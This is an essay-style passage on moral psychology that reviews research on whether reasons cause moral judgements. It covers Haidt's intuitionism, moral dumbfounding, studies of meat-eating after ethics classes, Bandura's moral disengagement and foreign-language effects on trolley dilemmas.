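Benjamin Lay gave reasons for opposing slavery, but they may not be what moved him. What he saw in Barbados may have revolted him, and he may have found the arguments later. The same doubt arises whenever someone judges a goal in words. If the words only justify a decision reached in some other way, it matters much less whether an agent can produce them.

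### Judgement first, reasons afterwards

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that people usually make moral judgements by intuition and then look for reasons to support them, as a lawyer builds a case for a client. By a *moral intuition* he means a judgement of good or bad that appears suddenly in consciousness, without any awareness of the steps that led to it. *Moral reasoning* is conscious and takes effort.

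His *social intuitionist model* has six parts, which one can illustrate with the employee whose silence would leave an innocent colleague to take the blame:

1. *Intuition.* She sees her colleague's worried face and at once feels that keeping quiet is wrong.
2. *Reasoning afterwards.* She looks for arguments that support this.
3. *Reasoned persuasion.* She gives the arguments to a friend, and they work if they trigger a new intuition in him.
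4. *Social persuasion.* The friend may also come to agree just because she thinks so.
5. *Reasoned judgement.* Occasionally she argues herself out of an intuition by logic.
6. *Private reflection.* She imagines being her colleague, and this gives her a new intuition that competes with the first.

Haidt thinks the first four explain most moral judgement. He expects the last two to be rare, though less so among philosophers. So he thinks moral talk does have an effect, but mostly on other people. Lay hid a neighbour's son to show the parents what enslaved parents suffered. Haidt could say that Lay was trying to give them an intuition, whether or not they noticed any inconsistency.

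Haidt also describes the intuitive system as common to all mammals, and the reasoning system as unique to humans over two and perhaps some language-trained apes. If he is right, people make most of their moral judgements without using language. This does not mean that other mammals make moral judgements, because he defines those as evaluations against virtues that a culture treats as obligatory.

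Much of Haidt's evidence concerns bias. People who condemn abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and some psychologists had concluded that the belief causes the judgement. He points out that the judgement could just as well cause the belief. In a 1979 experiment, students with strong opinions about the death penalty uncritically accepted research that supported their side and searched the opposing research for faults. The experiment shows how people defend opinions they already hold, but not how they arrived at them.

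### People who cannot say why

Haidt's most famous evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong. They mention birth defects, then remember the contraception. They say the siblings will suffer, and the interviewer reminds them that nobody did. Many end up saying they can't explain why but just know it is wrong. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*.

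The original interviews, which Haidt conducted with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy in 2000, involved only 31 American students. At first 20 percent said the siblings' behaviour was acceptable. By the end 32 percent did, and the rest still condemned it.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people had good reasons, which the interviewer had ruled out. They asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was from 0 to 100. The students found it easy to believe that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that no one would suffer bad consequences (20).

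The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. An experimenter told 19 of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their judgement, but 17 withdrew at least one of their reasons. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still doubted that the story would end well. When the experimenter pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

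Some had also given reasons that the reminder did not address. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, because he could have killed someone. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) similarly suggests that people condemn such acts because they could have caused harm.

In a third study, Royzman's group looked for people who condemned the siblings without having a reason. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when it harms nobody. Only four of the 14 had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of these four changed her judgement, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one dumbfounded student in 53. One in 14 would be a fairer figure, since the other 39 had reasons and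 so could not have counted as dumbfounded.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, object that agreeing with a reason does not show that a person's judgement depends on it. They imagine a man who declines to go swimming because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded, he agrees heartily, but the crowd was not why he declined. The researchers therefore excluded people from the count only if those people had both agreed with the reason and given it in their own words when asked to explain their judgement.

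| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 | 111 | 502 |
| Chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" | 20 | 21 | 88 |
| The same, leaving out anyone who agreed with a reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| The same, leaving out only those who had also stated it | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |

Their objection has some support. In the third study, more than half of the people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour also agreed with one of the supposed reasons for condemning it.

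McHugh and his co-authors went too far, however, when they also required people to apply the reason consistently. If someone said that the siblings risked harm but did not condemn boxing or rugby, the researchers no longer counted harm as her reason. But she might accept the risk of a broken nose for a good game and still object to the risk to a family.

Dumbfounding therefore seems to exist, but it is much less common than the first interviews suggested. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), an earlier study by the same group, interviewers challenged people about four stories, and people admitted having no reason in 17 percent of responses. Finding reasons also takes effort. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* reports an experiment with 1,686 people, who gave fewer reasons when a second task occupied their minds.

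Even a truly dumbfounded person may have a reason that she cannot put into words, just as native speakers of English can hear that "a red big house" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule. Someone who gives an excellent reason may have found it only after judging. To find out whether reasons cause judgements, experimenters have to give people reasons and see what changes, because interviews cannot settle the question.

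### Arguments that work when people have time

In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether arguments change moral judgements, using a story about Julie and Mark, siblings who have sex. Each participant read either a weak or a strong argument in the siblings' defence. The weak argument was that if they make love, there will be more love in the world. The strong one was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it can produce children with birth defects, so the disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who use contraception. Some participants then gave their judgement straight away, while others had to wait two minutes.

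People who answered immediately judged the siblings about the same whichever argument they had read. Those who waited were more lenient after the strong argument than after the weak one. If people only wanted to agree with the experimenter, the quality of the argument should not have mattered. Waiting alone does not explain the result either, because it made a difference only after the strong argument.

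Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a judgement, so the experiment does not refute him. It does make such reasoning look easier to produce than he suggests, since it took only a paragraph and two minutes, even with one of his own best examples. But this was one experiment, and the participants were judging two fictional strangers, so they had nothing to give up.

In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, the philosopher Cordelia Fine argues that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgement, and that some automatic judgements result from earlier reasoning. A student who once thought hard about factory farming may now feel uneasy on seeing a burger. Someone who saw only this reaction would conclude that it came from intuition. Similarly, someone watching Clark's chess player after long practice would not know that he once needed a sentence to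 remind him to keep his queen at home.

### What students bought for lunch

In 2020 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a test of whether people's judgements about their own goals affect what they pursue. The participants were 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses. Half studied the ethics of eating meat, and the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, had one 50-minute discussion, and could watch a related video.

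Afterwards, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other.

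A drop of seven percentage points is modest, but the students had spent only about an hour in discussion and were paying for their own food. They also had no need to impress the researchers each time they bought lunch. The receipts covered only a few weeks, so this study can't show whether the change lasted.

The same philosophers later repeated the class with 730 students and showed half of them a film with footage from factory farms. These students again bought less meat afterwards, while students not taking the course did not. The film had no detectable effect on the stated opinions of those who saw it, although it may have affected what they bought.

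A study by the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues gives better evidence about how long such effects last. They randomly assigned students at an American college to hear a talk about meat's effects on the climate and on health. Those who heard it ate less meat than the others, by between five and six percentage points, and the difference was still there three years later. Their reasons may have been partly selfish, since the talk covered health, but the study shows that spoken reasons can have a lasting effect on what people choose.

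None of these studies shows that the arguments themselves caused the changes. Students in a discussion also learn what their classmates and teacher think, and under Haidt's fourth process that alone would change people. To separate the two effects, a study would need to tell some students their classmates' opinions without giving any reasons.

### Professors of ethics

In 2014 Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 professors of ethics with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. The ethicists did not clearly behave better than both of the other groups on any of eight matters, which included voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails. The study relied on the professors' own answers, some of which Schwitzgebel and Rust could check against records or by sending emails themselves. If arguments improve conduct, one might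 expect ethicists to behave well, since they study arguments for a living.

Sixty percent of the ethicists said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the professors outside philosophy. The difference between 37 and 45 percent was small enough to be due to chance.

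This doesn't contradict the study of students. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared different people at one time, so they could not tell how the ethicists would have behaved without studying ethics. The other philosophers had probably heard the arguments about meat too. The effect of a new argument may also wear off after years of teaching it.

Schwitzgebel has suggested another explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, not to be good by an absolute standard. An ethicist can then decide that eating meat is worse than he thought and go on eating it because his colleagues do. His judgement about meat may have little effect on what he eats unless he also asks whether being no worse than his peers is a good enough goal.

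A person who judges a goal to be bad also has to work out how to do something else. The if-then plans that help people exercise might help here too. For example, a student could decide in advance what to order when her friends choose burgers.

### Words that make it easier to do wrong

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that people usually refrain from doing wrong because they expect to condemn themselves for it. He called the ways they avoid this *moral disengagement*, and many of them involve redescribing what they do. The employee has plenty to choose from:

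- She can call her silence "staying out of office politics", which is a *euphemism*.
- She can compare it with something worse, such as forging an email.
- She can tell herself that the manager drew his own conclusions, which shifts the responsibility.
- She can say that her colleague will soon find another job, which plays down the harm.
- She can decide that he was always careless and had it coming.

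Bandura argues that people have a motive to look for misleading frames, because these let them do what they want without feeling bad about it.

In 1975 Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested whether the way people are described changes how harshly others punish them. Male students had to supervise a group in another room and punish its bad decisions with electric shocks, choosing from ten levels of strength. The shocks were not real. Before they began, the students overheard a remark about the group on the intercom, apparently by accident. Some heard that its members were perceptive and understanding, some heard that they were an "animalistic, rotten bunch", and others heard no judgement of them. The students gave the strongest shocks to the group that had been insulted and the weakest to the group that had been praised.

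The remark gave the students no good reason to hurt anyone, but it made them willing to inflict more pain. They may have taken it as a sign of what the experimenter wanted, or they may have believed it and thought that rotten people deserved worse.

The experiment supports only part of Bandura's theory, because the students did not come up with the description themselves. Many people who do wrong have excuses, but they may have thought of them afterwards. Even a late excuse can do harm, since someone who has excused staying silent once will find it easier to do again.

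Bandura's work suggests that language can hinder moral judgement as well as support it. Language gives people more ways to describe a goal, but some of those descriptions keep them from evaluating it. For example, someone who wants a promotion can describe that goal in more flattering terms, which an agent without language could not do.

### Different answers in a second language

In 2014 Albert Costa, Boaz Keysar and colleagues gave speakers of several languages a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. According to the magazine Nautilus, 20 percent of those who read it in their native language said they would push the man, compared with 33 percent of those who read it in a foreign one. In 2015 Janet Geipel and colleagues reported that people also condemned incest and eating a dead pet less harshly in a foreign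 language.

Many psychologists explained this by saying that a foreign language arouses less emotion and so lets people think more rationally. Nautilus went further and suggested that speaking a second language might be "one of the most moral things you can do".

Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable*, accepts the findings but rejects this explanation. She cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, which found a robust effect for dilemmas where one must harm somebody personally. The effect was smaller among people who said they read the foreign language well. It does not appear consistently when one only has to pull a switch. One experiment found it in Swedish speakers who used French, but not in those who used Norwegian, which is much closer to Swedish.

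When people consider moral dilemmas in a foreign language, they respond less to moral rules and also, though less reliably, less to consequences. Researchers estimate the two responses separately by using sets of dilemmas that vary independently whether an action breaks a moral rule and whether it does more good than harm. If a foreign language made people better at counting lives, they should respond more to consequences, not less.

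Dias Costa explains how weaker concern for both the rule against killing and the lives at stake can look like greater concern for saving more people. Suppose the rule has a strength of 10 for someone and the five lives have a strength of 6. If using a foreign language halves both, they become 5 and 3. The rule's advantage falls from 4 to 2, so a smaller additional consideration is enough to make her push the man. If that leads her to push him, she chooses to save the five people even though she cares less about them than before.

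Dias Costa thinks the rule loses more because it is harder to express. "One dies and five live" needs only a few words and some arithmetic. Explaining why one may not use a man as a brake, even to save others, takes a much larger vocabulary. Someone who can't find those words may give up the thought and rely on the numbers. She describes a hospital committee discussing in English whether to end a patient's treatment. The statistics are easy to translate, but the mother's account of a promise comes late and in pieces. Dias Costa recommends letting people state their reasons in their own language first.

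### Whether the missing words explain the answers

Dias Costa offers no new data, and her explanation has some problems. If effort pushes people towards counting lives, other kinds of effort should do the same. But in a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 studies with over 14,000 participants, Paul Rehren found that distracting, tiring or hurrying people had almost no overall effect on their answers to such dilemmas. She replies that her explanation requires only that effort make it harder to put moral rules into words. But participants typically just choose whether to push the man, without being asked to explain, so this difficulty could change their choice only if they make it partly by giving themselves reasons.

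Whether rule-based reasons are harder to state is also uncertain. Dias Costa points to a 2025 study in which groups paid more attention to consequences than individuals did, perhaps because consequences are easier to argue about. However, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms, and no more or less sensitive to consequences. Evidently people can find rule-based reasons when asked, at least when working alone.

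A foreign language might also weaken a moral rule by calling up a less vivid picture of the man falling, or fewer memories of a parent saying that something is wrong. Reduced distress does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Geipel's group found that people felt less distress in the foreign language but that this did not account for their different judgements.

The foreign-language effect is still a problem for the view that words merely report a judgement already made without them. On that view, people who understood the story equally well should judge it the same way in any language. But the effect doesn't show that people judge in sentences, because the foreign language also affects how they take in the story. A better experiment would have bilingual people read the dilemma in their native language and then think it over aloud in either their native or their foreign language.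 If those who used the foreign language were still more willing to push the man, the difference would come from the language they reasoned in.

If Dias Costa is right, the effect supports the weak claim, since people with more words available can keep more kinds of reason in mind. It does little to support the strong claim, because two thirds of Costa and Keysar's participants refused to push the man even in the foreign language. Most of them could therefore still recognise a wrong that they might have struggled to explain.
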